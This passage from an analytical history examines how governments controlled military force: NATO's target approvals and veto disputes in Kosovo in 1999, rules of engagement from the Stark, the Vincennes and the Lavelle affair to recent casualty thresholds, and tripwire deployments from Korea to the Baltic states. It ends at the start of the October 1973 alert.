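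Some governments blocked a target altogether. Others refused to attack it themselves but let an ally do so, or would not let aircraft based on their soil attack it. Every day Short's staff sent an order matching targets with aircraft, and the national contingents asked their capitals whether they could carry it out. If a refusal came early, Short gave the target to a country with a less restrictive reading of the law. If a refusal came after takeoff, he canceled the strike. Air Force Magazine's *Short's View of the Air Campaign* (1999) describes controllers relaying the recall through radar planes and tankers to aircraft already on their way, which left the mission commander without part of his formation.

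Approving only some of the targets in a group could also keep an attack from achieving its purpose. An official told GAO that planners had submitted several targets at an oil refinery to stop its production. They received permission for only some, and the refinery kept operating in part.

Short did not need any NATO government's permission to attack tanks and other mobile targets. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* describes how aircraft took off without an assigned location. They either searched for a type of target or went where the operations center or a controller in another aircraft sent them. The U.S. government had given pilots similar freedom on armed reconnaissance over North Vietnam.

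On April 14, American F-16s attacked a convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo. Their leader had seen evenly spaced vehicles of the same size and color, and an airborne command post used drone pictures to confirm that they were military. When somebody reported possible tractors, he stopped the attack and called in pilots with powerful binoculars, who saw what looked like civilian vehicles among the military ones. Serbian news reports said 80 civilians had died. Short, apparently describing the same attack, said he had to watch the recording five times before he could see that the vehicles were tractors pulling wagons. No government had reviewed the strike beforehand, but a minister shown the same picture would be unlikely to have recognized the tractors either.

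### The air commander's complaint

After he retired, Short made his case to military lawyers in a lecture, *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*. He said he had spent 34 years expecting political leaders to set objectives and leave the individual targets to him. In Kosovo, he said, "Targeting was not mine to decide." He thought the governments had picked targets that were unlikely to sway Milosevic, and he called the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design".

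Short's examples include the "Rock-and-roll Bridge", apparently one of the places in Belgrade where people held concerts during the bombing. France refused to attack it or let anyone else attack it. Short complained that a country providing less than a tenth of the effort could forbid the United States to bomb a target. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* says the United States supplied 700 of the 1,055 aircraft. In Short's view, Washington could have set the terms before the first night, because NATO could not fight this war without American aircraft. It didn't, because it expected the war to be over in three nights.

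Short was angriest about a rule on bridges. Around the fiftieth day, he recalled, two F-16s destroyed a bridge outside Nis on a Saturday afternoon. It was market day, and about twenty Serbian civilians were on or near the bridge. Senior NATO leaders then told him to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning, and never on weekends, holidays or market days.

Accounts of this rule differ. A Hoover Institution article by an airman who flew in the campaign connects it with an earlier strike near Nis, in which a guided bomb hit a bridge as a passenger train was crossing. The article quotes Short's Senate testimony of October 1999, in which the permitted hours ended at four. Someone may have confused the two strikes, but in both accounts the same kind of rule followed.

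Short accepted that the rule might save civilians, and he told Air Force Magazine that attacking at night helped his crews survive. But he objected that the Serbs would notice the pattern within about two days and then have to defend their bridges for only five hours a night. He estimated that this made the danger to his crews three to five times greater. He gave no calculation, and we cannot check the figure against losses, because NATO lost only two aircraft to enemy fire in the whole campaign and rescued both pilots.

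The rule moved danger from people crossing bridges to the crews bombing the bridges. Weighing those lives against each other was a political decision that the governments were entitled to make. But they needed to know how much more danger the crews would face, and Short is convincing when he says the governments mostly reacted to pictures of the dead.

### Approving categories

Short proposed that the leaders approve categories of targets instead. He would have given the American, British, French, German and Italian leaders a list that included arms production, command posts, power grids, transport links, field forces and air defenses. They could have named individual targets to spare, which he would have put on a no-strike list. He would then have chosen what to hit and when. Category approval would probably have prevented most of the late refusals, because the governments would have had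 to object before his staff planned the day's missions.

According to Lambeth, about a week into the war the North Atlantic Council, which represents all the member governments, gave Clark general permission to attack air defenses, command posts, field forces and sources of supply. Only the more sensitive targets still went to Washington, London and Paris for approval. The delays that Short disliked came mainly from these targets, which governments were least likely to let a commander choose alone.

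A no-strike list also would not have settled the problem at Nis, because the governments objected only to bombing the bridge while people were crossing it. They responded with a rule for a whole category of targets. That rule was closer to Short's system than to individual approval, and he disliked it at least as much as any veto. Reviewing bridges one at a time would have been slower, but it would not have revealed to the enemy when every strike would come.

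The allies might also have struggled to agree on categories of targets. Short wanted to attack Belgrade's electricity supply on the first night. American aircraft shut off power to most of Serbia for three nights from May 24, but by then the allies had been at war for two months. If Short had asked them in March to approve "power grids" as a category, some would probably have ruled out every target in it.

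### Why the governments kept control

The governments' best argument for approving targets is that the campaign could go on only as long as all of them supported it. *Air Chief's Kosovo Lesson* (Kozaryn, 1999) reports that Clark told the Senate every country had its own domestic politics, and that some had coalition governments or old ties in the region. GAO found that one party threatened to leave its country's coalition government if NATO used ground troops. American support was not solid either. On April 28, a resolution authorizing the air campaign failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote.

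Clark later said that no set of targets was more important than keeping NATO's consensus. The Hoover Institution article, which quotes him, concludes that the alliance had to choose between limited force and no force, because it would never have agreed to the opening attack that Short wanted. Some senior American officials likewise told GAO that the campaign might never have begun if certain allies had known it would last almost three months.

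Short made a similar point, though he did not seem to notice its implication. He said that the only American national interest in the war was the survival of NATO in some successful form. If so, a strike that split the alliance would have damaged what the United States was fighting for. He could argue that a particular target would not split it, but that was a judgment about French or German politics, on which an air commander had no special expertise.

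Military officials thought this caution greatly prolonged the operation. GAO interviewed more than 50 of the operation's leaders, and some senior officials estimated that it lasted two or three times as long as necessary. They had no way of testing that, and they were judging a process that had frustrated them. But the delay mostly harmed people who had no say in it. Roberts notes that the bombing failed at first to stop the violence against the Kosovars and probably made it worse. The British government estimated that about 10,000 Albanians were killed during the campaign.

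Sharing target information among so many governments also made it harder to keep secret. Clark said after the war that at least one ally had leaked targeting information to Yugoslavia. The Americans had withheld some information from their allies, including details of missions by their stealth aircraft and cruise missiles.

The Hoover Institution article shows that senior officials also reviewed targets in the 1991 Gulf War, so airmen are only partly right when they contrast it with Kosovo as a war in which the president set the objective and left the rest to the commanders. Secretary of State James Baker went over the target list two days before the war began. After American bombs killed more than 200 civilians in a Baghdad bunker, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed every proposed strike on the city, and the number of targets hit there fell from 25 in the previous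 two weeks to five in the last two. These reviews caused less resentment than those in Kosovo, probably because the allies and the commanders mostly agreed on their aims.

### Clark and Short disagree

In 1999 the commanders themselves disagreed about which targets mattered most. Clark's top priority was the Yugoslav army in Kosovo because, according to *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, he considered ground forces the final guarantee of Milosevic's power. Short thought Milosevic had written off his Third Army, which was in Kosovo, and wanted to attack "the head of the snake", meaning the leaders in Belgrade and whatever kept them in power and comfort.

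Clark and Short argued about which targets mattered most at their daily video conference. One day, as aircraft were about to attack the special police headquarters in Belgrade, Short called the target "the jewel in the crown". Clark replied that his jewel was the B-52 bombers over Kosovo. When Short said they had different jewelers, Clark answered, "My jeweler outranks yours."

Much of the dispute was about facts. Short estimated that ten flights against Belgrade would all hit something that mattered, while ten over Kosovo might find one tank or none, because NATO had no army there to force Yugoslav troops out of hiding. One high-ranking official told GAO that destroying a single tank often took 15 flights. Clark could answer that those troops were expelling the people NATO had gone to war to protect. Lambeth, who mostly sympathizes with Short on tactics, accepts that NATO had to attack the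 troops because its civilian leaders would otherwise have lost faith in the bombing.

Even perfect forecasts would not have removed the whole disagreement. The governments would still have had to decide how much hardship to impose on people in Belgrade, and whether to attack the forces doing the killing even if pressure elsewhere might end the war sooner. One NATO official recalled Clark describing the aim as taking Yugoslavia away from Milosevic so that it could become democratic. No government had announced that aim, which would have justified a different list of targets.

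When Short asked the governments to leave targeting to professionals, he did not specify which professionals he meant. Under the chain of command, Clark would have decided on individual targets, and he would have sent more aircraft to Kosovo. They compromised as more aircraft arrived, when Short persuaded Clark that NATO could bomb the army in Kosovo and targets around Belgrade at the same time.

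### The Chinese embassy

On May 7 an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Most accounts say three people died, though Lambeth says four, and 26 people went to the hospital. The strike caused a crisis between Washington and Beijing, interrupted efforts to negotiate an end to the war, and led political leaders to stop bombing targets in Belgrade for two weeks.

The crew that bombed the Chinese embassy hit the building they had been ordered to hit. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, proposed by the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or in choosing targets. Officials there had the arms agency's correct street address but worked out the wrong location for it, and they did not know that the embassy had moved into the building they picked four years earlier. American officials later admitted relying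 on an outdated map. There was a no-strike list, but it did not prevent the bombing.

Pressure to find targets had contributed to the mistake. Clark first asked for 5,000 candidates, then lowered the goal to 2,000 when his staff told him that Serbia did not have 5,000 legitimate aim points. He later explained that he wanted a large round number to get past the daily struggle over approvals. The number became a proxy measure, as the body count had in Vietnam, but the length of the list showed only how busy the staff had been. Planners told researchers that they sometimes chose targets only because someone had approved them. Short recalled that in the last ten days he was told to attack only targets with little risk to civilians, regardless of their likely effect on Milosevic.

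High-level reviewers can ask whether a government should attack an arms agency in the middle of a capital, or whether the blast might reach a hospital. But they need other information to confirm that the building in the photograph is the arms agency. The officers, lawyers and officials who approved this target relied on the same mistaken identification. More approvals would not have corrected the error, but someone with a separate source might have. In the Gulf War, planners contacted foreign governments whenever they were unsure where an embassy was.

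Short called the strike a failure of intelligence, not targeting, which is fair to his crews. But it shows a weakness in his own proposal as well as in the system he disliked, because a commander working from approved categories would have needed the same information about the building. His planners would still have bombed an embassy correctly marked on a no-strike list if they believed they were aiming at something else.

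### Why Milosevic gave in

Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on June 3, and his last forces left Kosovo on June 20. Short attributed Milosevic's decision to the total weight of the bombing, especially the loss of electricity, fuel and bridges. General Sir Michael Jackson, the British officer who led the peacekeeping force into Kosovo, thought Russia's decision to back the Western terms was the most important event. He later told a parliamentary committee that the bombing of Serbia had probably mattered much more than the damage to the army in Kosovo. Others emphasize the fear of a ground invasion, which NATO had begun to consider seriously by the end of May, or the war-crimes indictment of Milosevic a week before he lost Moscow's support.

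Lambeth thinks the bombing mattered most, because an invasion would have taken months to prepare while the bombs were falling every day. Nardulli and colleagues put more weight on the lack of a ground threat, and argue that publicly ruling one out let Milosevic disperse his army and continue the expulsions. Lambeth wrote for the Air Force and Nardulli and colleagues for the Army, which doesn't make either study wrong, but none of them had access to Milosevic's own reasons. The heavy strikes on the power grid, the indictment, the talk of invasion and the Russian decision all came within about two weeks, so we can't tell from the timing which of them persuaded him.

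If Short was right that the attacks on Serbia's power and transport were decisive, that would be good evidence that he had understood Milosevic better than Clark had. But the 19 governments might still have split if he had made those attacks on March 24, when many of them expected a war of a few days. The alliance held, but this does not show that it needed every veto, since nobody knows which strike, if any, would have broken it.

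The outcome shows that an alliance can win with a slow and often muddled approval process when its opponent cannot do much to its aircraft. NATO flew about 38,000 missions and lost no one to enemy fire, so it could usually wait two weeks for a target or call a formation home without serious consequences. Short said afterwards that his airmen's frustration had stayed "under control" because losses were so low. He thought the alliance would have had to reconsider its strategy and its rules if it had been losing aircraft regularly.

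## How do rules of engagement carry political limits into combat?

NATO's limit on the hours for bombing Serbian bridges was a rule of engagement, an order that states when, where, against whom and how the military may use force. Governments need such rules because they can review only a few strikes in advance, and most decisions to fire fall to people who have no time to ask. A pilot who learns that a missile radar is tracking him has a few seconds to respond, so ministers who care what he does must tell him beforehand.

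### What the rules contain

American forces abroad start from standing rules that the defense secretary approves. The Department of Defense (2023) released the 2005 version with its secret passages removed. These rules separate self-defense from force used to accomplish a mission, such as seizing a port. Higher authorities may limit the force a unit uses for its mission, but the unit's commander always has the right and the duty to defend it. Troops forbidden to attack a village may still fire back at gunmen shooting at them from it.

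Self-defense can begin before the enemy shoots. A hostile act is an attack on American forces or on people and property they have orders to protect, or force used directly to obstruct their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, though "imminent" need not mean immediate. An officer at any level can judge whether a threat meets the definition. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or sign of hostile intent, unless they are surrendering or out of action. That declaration comes close to deciding whom the country is fighting, so the rules restrict who can make it.

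The US standing rules of engagement are generally permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone above them has reserved or restricted it. Each operation can add supplemental measures. Those numbered 001 to 099 cover actions that need the defense secretary's approval, and those numbered 100 to 599 let commanders limit their own forces. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US Army lawyers, gives the example of a commander whose rules allow artillery fire that nobody is observing. He forbids it and adds the restriction to the rules he passes on to his units.

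If the rules are unclear or too tight for a mission, the commander's staff and lawyer send a message up the chain of command requesting a change and explaining why it is needed. Each headquarters along the way can refuse the request. The handbook advises care in asking for anything that needs approval from the President or the defense secretary, who have probably considered it already. Commanders must also report when they tighten rules that the secretary approved, because forbidding what the government wanted troops to be free to do also changes its policy.

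Soldiers usually get the rules on a pocket card, written in short sentences, that lists any forces declared hostile and the people or property they may protect with deadly force. When the rules change, the handbook suggests printing the new card in another color and destroying the old ones.

### Law, policy and tactics

A ban on shelling near villages could be based on law, policy or tactics. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to them would be excessive for the military gain. The government may forbid a lawful attack because it wants to reassure an ally or avoid widening the war. Shelling may also be tactically unwise, perhaps because it would warn the enemy that infantry is coming.

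The reason for a ban determines who can lift it. No commander can waive a legal ban, but the government can lift one that rests on policy, as Nixon did when he mined Haiphong. The local commander should decide tactics, and the handbook recommends keeping them out of the rules altogether because tactical rules only make units less flexible. An officer who mistakes a policy limit for law may never ask for a change that the government would gladly make.

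### The Stark and the Vincennes

Political scientist Scott Sagan's 1991 article "Rules of Engagement" describes two errors. Rules that are too tight can leave forces unable to protect themselves or do their job, while rules that are too loose can start or widen a fight that the government wanted to avoid. Two American warships in the Persian Gulf were involved in disasters of these kinds within fourteen months of each other, in 1987 and 1988.

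On May 17, 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark. Iraqi aircraft regularly attacked ships trading with Iran, and the Americans did not regard Iraq as an enemy. The crew tracked the jet but radioed a warning only in the last minutes and never fired at it. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. Navy investigators concluded that the rules had allowed the captain to defend his ship before it was hit. New guidance then stressed that captains should not wait to be hit before defending their ships.

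On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both military and civilian flights. The crew mistook it for a fighter, and some reported that it was descending toward them, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The airliner did not answer their warnings, and Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after it took off.

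Suppose *p* is the probability that an approaching aircraft is attacking. Let *L* be the harm if the captain wrongly holds fire and *M* the harm if he shoots down a harmless aircraft. He should fire when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *M*, which means when *p* > *M* / (*L* + *M*).

If the two harms count equally, he should fire once an attack is more likely than not. If the government considers destroying an airliner three times as bad as losing sailors to a missile, he should wait until he is 75 percent sure. Better radar and training can improve his estimate of *p* and so reduce both errors. But the weight of *L* against *M* is a political choice, and rules of engagement can give him only a rough idea of it.

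Neither disaster proves that the written rules were wrong. Both captains had the authority to make the right choice, and both misjudged the aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same airliner and decided that it was no threat. But Rogers knew what had happened to the Stark, and he had good reason to think that his superiors would forgive firing too soon more readily than waiting too long. Captains interpret the rules partly in light of what happened to earlier captains who misread them.

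### From the Paris talks to a pilot's headset

Diplomatic concerns also shaped the rules for American flights over North Vietnam. In 1968 Johnson stopped bombing the North to bring Hanoi to peace talks. Nixon kept the halt, but American reconnaissance flights continued, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*. North Vietnam seemed to have promised not to fire on them. When it did, Washington sent fighter escorts and allowed them to strike the air defenses that had fired, which officials called "protective reaction".

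According to Clodfelter's *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (2026), technicians then perfected a receiver that sounded a tone in the pilot's headset when the radar guiding a missile or gun locked on. By 1971 the rule let fighters strike a site south of the 20th parallel if it fired or was "activated against" American aircraft. A pilot could attack if he heard the tone, but otherwise he was supposed to fly on, even over a missile site he could see. This allowed Washington to protect its airmen while keeping its promise not to resume the bombing.

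In late 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their long-range radars to their missile sites, so missile crews could wait until the last moment to switch on their own radar. Pilots got little or no warning, and the Americans lost two aircraft this way in December. General John Lavelle, who commanded the Seventh Air Force in Saigon, concluded that the linked radars were "activated against" every American aircraft over the North. Under that interpretation, the rule's condition was met before his pilots took off, so he could plan attacks in advance under a rule that allowed them to respond to attacks.

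### What had Washington authorized?

Lavelle had reason to think his superiors would approve. He said he had asked Defense Secretary Melvin Laird for looser rules. According to his account, quoted in WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012), Laird told him to make "a liberal interpretation" in the field and not to bring the question to Washington. In December an Air Force general told commanders on behalf of Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to use the rules more aggressively. But when Lavelle bombed a radar station at Moc Chau in January 1972, the Chiefs said they sympathized but the raid did not fit the rules, and told him not to do it again.

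On January 23 Lavelle's aircraft bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi, and a crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle told his staff that they could not report "no reaction". He later said he had meant them to report hostile radar. His subordinates took it as an order to report enemy fire, and the computer form had no category for radar. An intelligence sergeant, Lonnie Franks, wrote to his senator about the false reports. The Air Force's inspector general counted 28 unauthorized missions, and in March the Air Force chief of staff, General John Ryan, removed Lavelle from command. Lavelle retired as a major general, two ranks lower.

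White House recordings have since strengthened Lavelle's case. On February 3, 1972, Nixon told Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador in Saigon, that General Creighton Abrams, Lavelle's superior there, could hit missile sites: "Do it, but don't say it." *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that four days later Moorer authorized some strikes and ordered commanders to keep them secret. *It's a bad rap for him* (Moss and Nichter, 2010) places the decision a day before the talk with Bunker, when Nixon heard that commanders had to ask permission for each missile site and said, "Let's change that." But he was discussing what to do after North Vietnam launched its expected offensive, which began only after Lavelle had lost his command.

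The dates also weaken the case for Lavelle, because three of the disputed raids took place before February and Nixon's words that month could not have authorized them. In 2010 Senators Carl Levin and John McCain objected to restoring Lavelle's rank. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (2023), they pointed out that he had authorized seven strikes while Nixon was in China, when the President had wanted none. Clodfelter answers that Nixon received daily reports on the bombing throughout the trip. He also says that accurate summaries of about 70 percent of the disputed strikes went up the chain to Laird and Nixon, and nobody complained to Lavelle or Abrams.

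In 2015 William Webster, a former FBI director who reviewed the case for the Air Force, found that Lavelle's superiors and Nixon had approved the strikes orally or by implication, outside the accepted reading of the written rules, but that Lavelle bore some responsibility for the false reports. Congress posthumously promoted Lavelle to lieutenant general in the defense act for fiscal 2025. The Department of Defense (2025) told his family's representatives that the promotion changed his official record and was not merely an honor. Clodfelter still wants the fourth star restored, arguing that Webster's committee never saw documents that remained classified until late 2015.

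Webster's division seems about right. Lavelle probably did much of what Nixon and Laird wanted, but Laird had told him not to use the procedure for requesting new rules, which let Laird get more bombing without signing an order that Congress or the newspapers might have discovered. The false reports mattered even though senior officers hardly read them, because written records let people outside the chain of command check whether a force is obeying its rules.

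### Thirty civilians

A civilian-casualty threshold, like the one in Kosovo, expresses a political judgment as a number. Planners use the weapon, the building and the likely number of people nearby to estimate how many civilians a strike will probably kill, then compare that estimate with the threshold. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed Rumsfeld's approval. That July, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

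The law sets no such figure. Killing five civilians to destroy one truck might be illegal, while killing forty to destroy a major headquarters might not. The threshold set how many expected deaths made a strike Rumsfeld's responsibility, and his record suggests that it did little to prevent such strikes. It also applied to each strike separately, so ten strikes expected to kill 25 people each could have killed 250 without any being referred to him. A single number is easy to apply or write into software, but a government that relies on it may lose sight of the total.

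In Afghanistan, the limits on force tightened as the political aim changed. In July 2009 McChrystal, whose strategy depended on winning over the population, told his officers to limit air strikes on homes. He warned against "winning tactical victories - but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians. Later accounts put the civilian-casualty threshold for planned strikes at or near zero. Many soldiers thought the restrictions were getting them killed. At Ganjgal that September, a headquarters failed to provide most of the fire support that an ambushed force requested, and five Americans died. Investigators blamed negligent officers, not the directive. In 2010 Petraeus, who had replaced McChrystal, barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval.

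The number of civilian deaths commanders could accept rose again in the campaign against Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized parts of Iraq and Syria. CNN reported that commanders were willing to accept up to 50 civilian deaths in a January 2016 strike on a store of the group's cash in Mosul. By that April, according to USA Today, they could accept up to ten in some areas. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis dropped a requirement in Afghanistan that enemy fighters be close to friendly forces before aircraft could attack them.

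The political scientist Neta Crawford calculated that civilian deaths from international air strikes in Afghanistan rose by about 330 percent between 2016 and 2019. Over the same period, the number of weapons American aircraft released there grew more than fivefold. This suggests that deaths rose because there were many more strikes, not because each strike became more dangerous. A threshold for individual strikes would hardly reflect that increase.

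### The argument over looser rules

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks the rules now endanger the soldiers who follow them. In *The War on Warriors* (2024) he recalls a military lawyer in Iraq telling his platoon that they could not shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher until he aimed it at them. Hegseth told his men to ignore the advice. In February 2025 CBS News reported that he had given commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids. That September he promised assembled generals an end to "overbearing rules of engagement".

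Hegseth's strongest argument is that hesitation can kill, as it did aboard the Stark, and that a soldier under threat usually knows more than a lawyer at headquarters. But the standing rules already let troops fire at a threat before it becomes an attack. If the lawyer said what Hegseth remembers, he was either describing stricter rules or explaining the standing rules badly. Better training would fix that without changing the limits on planned strikes, where commanders often have hours to decide.

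His critics say the administration is dismantling the department's means of protecting civilians. The Intercept (2026) reports that the inspector general found that, by the end of fiscal 2025, the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives in a 2022 plan to help the military track, investigate and reduce civilian harm. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, blamed cuts in staff and money, and said the results included wasted munitions, damaged alliances and propaganda for enemies. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader that defunding the program broke the law.

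At the end of 2024, before Trump took office, the inspector general's office chose to examine the plan, as Just Security notes. Its findings show that the department neglected the program, but not that looser rules have caused more deaths. Research on earlier wars partly supports the critics. Luke Condra and colleagues found in 2010 that insurgent attacks in Afghanistan increased in the weeks after international forces killed civilians, though they found no such effect in Iraq. Looser rules may protect one patrol but endanger later ones. To find out whether this happens, the department would need the investigators and records that the 2022 plan was supposed to provide.

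## When are deployments and alert levels political acts?

A government influences its enemies in peacetime through its force posture, meaning where it stations forces, how many there are and how ready they are to fight. An enemy considering an attack studies this posture for signs of what the government would do in a war, and so do allies deciding whether to trust its promises. Staffs, however, often treat these choices as questions of manpower, training and maintenance.

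### Tripwire forces

A tripwire force is a deployment too small to stop an attack, meant to draw its home country into the war if the force is attacked. During the Cold War, about 12,000 Western troops, 7,000 of them American, were stationed in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He reasoned that no American government could let their deaths pass without fighting, and that the Soviet leaders knew it. A treaty was a weaker commitment, because it left each ally to decide how much help to send.

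On this theory the force's fighting power hardly matters. A staff that judged the force by ordinary military standards would probably recommend enlarging it or bringing it home. The Joint Chiefs favored withdrawing from South Korea, advising in September 1947 that the United States had little strategic interest in keeping its 45,000 troops there and could use them better elsewhere. The last combat unit left in June 1949, and several hundred advisers remained.

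Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, use Soviet records to trace the American withdrawal from South Korea. In March 1949, North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, and Stalin refused, partly for that reason. By September the North Koreans put the number at between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting on a quick victory so that the Americans would "not have time to come to their senses". Reiter and Poast conclude that a substantial force deterred the attack in 1949 and a tripwire failed to do so in 1950.

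Between the two conversations, the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won the civil war in China, and either could have made Stalin bolder. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the invasion. They are more convincing in arguing against the rival explanation that Stalin relied on a January 1950 speech in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defense line. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a smokescreen, and Stalin kept worrying about American intervention after it. In any case, the Joint Chiefs had considered where 45,000 men would be most useful, but Stalin cared whether he could win before more American troops arrived.

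American advisers in South Korea failed to prevent the invasion, and the United States did not need their deaths as a reason to intervene. President Truman sent forces within days, although few Americans had died. Reiter and Poast think attackers are often tempted by a fait accompli, in which they capture territory quickly before help can arrive. An attacker may expect the defender to be furious and still go ahead, believing that a counterattack will not seem worthwhile once he has dug in. They recommend stationing enough troops to change the local balance of forces or at least slow the attack.

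West Berlin is the best-known apparent success of a tripwire force. Reiter and Poast argue that the garrison had nothing to deter, because Soviet and East German records contain no plan to invade the city, even as a contingency. Those records cannot rule out the possibility that the garrison is why nobody planned an invasion. But the American government was wary of its own tripwire. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, officials saw that soldiers' deaths might drag them into a war and took steps to make such deaths less likely. An attacker who noticed this would have had some reason to doubt that the deaths would lead to war.

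### Would the public demand a war?

Tripwire theory depends on people at home wanting to fight once their soldiers have died. In two experiments on American opinion, Musgrave and Ward (2021, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*) found that hypothetical attacks on troops stationed abroad raised support for escalation only modestly. The increase seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation.

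Musgrave and Ward's *The Tripwire Effect* (2023) used a vignette experiment and a conjoint experiment, and found that the tripwire effect was "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume. In a vignette experiment, people read a short story about a crisis, and researchers randomly vary one detail, such as whether American soldiers were attacked. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features at once and compare how much each one matters.

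A survey excerpted in HotAir's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) tested reasons for helping a country under attack, including the presence of troops there.

| What respondents read | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops there, compared with none | About +3 points |
| Tens of thousands there, compared with none | About +3 points |
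| A treaty of alliance with the country | About +5 points |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | About +5 points |
| Roughly even odds of success, compared with near certainty | About −6 points |
| Probable failure, compared with near certainty of success | About −15 points |

A few thousand troops raised support as much as tens of thousands did, as Schelling might have expected. But the chance of winning mattered about five times as much as the presence of troops. This supports Reiter and Poast's argument, because a larger deployed force makes winning more likely.

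These results come from people imagining an attack, without pictures of the dead or a president's speech. Reiter and Poast also cite real cases. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but there was no public outcry and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. None of these men had been defending an ally from conquest, so the comparison with Berlin is loose. But the cases suggest that presidents can play down soldiers' deaths to stay out of a war, or use them to enter one.

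*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues the opposite. It predicts that an attack on even a small force leaves its government little choice but to fight, because of a nationalism found in every country. The surveys are evidence against this for Americans, but an attacker acts on what he expects Americans to do, so the tripwire may still deter him if he shares Schelling's view of them.

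### Rotations in the Baltic states

In 2016 NATO decided to station four battalions on its eastern border, one each in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. In a RAND war game that year, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. NATO later moved from a strategy of retaliation to a promise to defend all its territory. A Latvian analyst told DW that the earlier strategy had implied Russia might occupy part of the Baltic states first.

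American battalions also rotated through the region. In June 2026 about 1,000 American soldiers left Lithuania and were not replaced, ending a continuous presence of six years, according to Centrum.cz's *Litva platí, jen aby Američané neodešli* (2026), a Czech report that draws on Reuters. That month Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a review of American forces in Europe that could last six months. Most of the American unit in Estonia had also gone home, which the public learned when the defense minister told local journalists, according to Apps (2026), *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries*. On June 30 the American general commanding NATO's land forces in Europe promised in Estonia that the United States would stand with its allies, according to The Straits Times' *US will stand with European allies in defence of Baltics* (2026).

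In September Washington announced replacements. Lithuania expected two battalions, about a thousand soldiers in all, to arrive by the end of October and stay for nine months, according to Großwald's *Two US Battalions to Lithuania by the End of October* (2026). Estonia expected a unit like its previous one to arrive in November. ERR News' *US to send new troop contingent to Estonia, ministry confirms* (2026) reports that American officials called this decision separate from the review, while Estonia's foreign minister said the troops in the region sent "a very clear message to Russia".

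On tripwire theory, the summer gap in the American rotation was worse than a smaller battalion would have been, because an attack would have met few or no Americans. On Reiter and Poast's theory it mattered less, since a thousand soldiers could do little by themselves to stop the Russian army. Russia did not attack, but that doesn't show which theory is right, because nobody outside Moscow knows whether it considered attacking. An officer who manages unit rotations might see the gap as a scheduling delay, but Lithuania's new government took it seriously enough to write uninterrupted American presence into its program.

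Hiding tripwire troops to protect them also raises a political question. Clingendael's *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026), a Dutch study, argues that modern surveillance makes forward forces easier to find and may tempt Russia to strike them first. It recommends dispersed forces that are hard to detect, with a limited human presence. That could save lives, but a tripwire deters only an enemy who knows it is there, so how well a staff hides a battalion also affects how much of the commitment the enemy can see.

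### The night of October 24, 1973

A government can also change its military posture by putting its forces on alert without moving them. The United States grades readiness on the DEFCON scale, from 5 (normal) to 1 (war imminent). It raised its alert level in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbors.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6. The Soviet Union armed them and the United States armed Israel. On October 22 the two superpowers arranged a cease-fire through the United Nations, but Israeli troops kept advancing and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Egyptian President Anwar Sadat asked both superpowers to send troops to enforce the cease-fire. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) traces what followed through American documents. Times below are in Washington time, and a few details come from participants' memoirs and later releases.

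- **Early evening, October 24.** Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, heard that Moscow would support sending Soviet and American troops. He told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, "if you want confrontation, we will have to have one."
- **Just before 10 p.m.** Dobrynin telephoned with a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. It proposed sending troops together. If the Americans refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".
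- **About 10:40 p.m.** Kissinger opened a meeting of the White House crisis group. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, Admiral Moorer of the Joint Chiefs, the director of the CIA and Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, attended. Nixon was upstairs, and Haig had advised against waking him.
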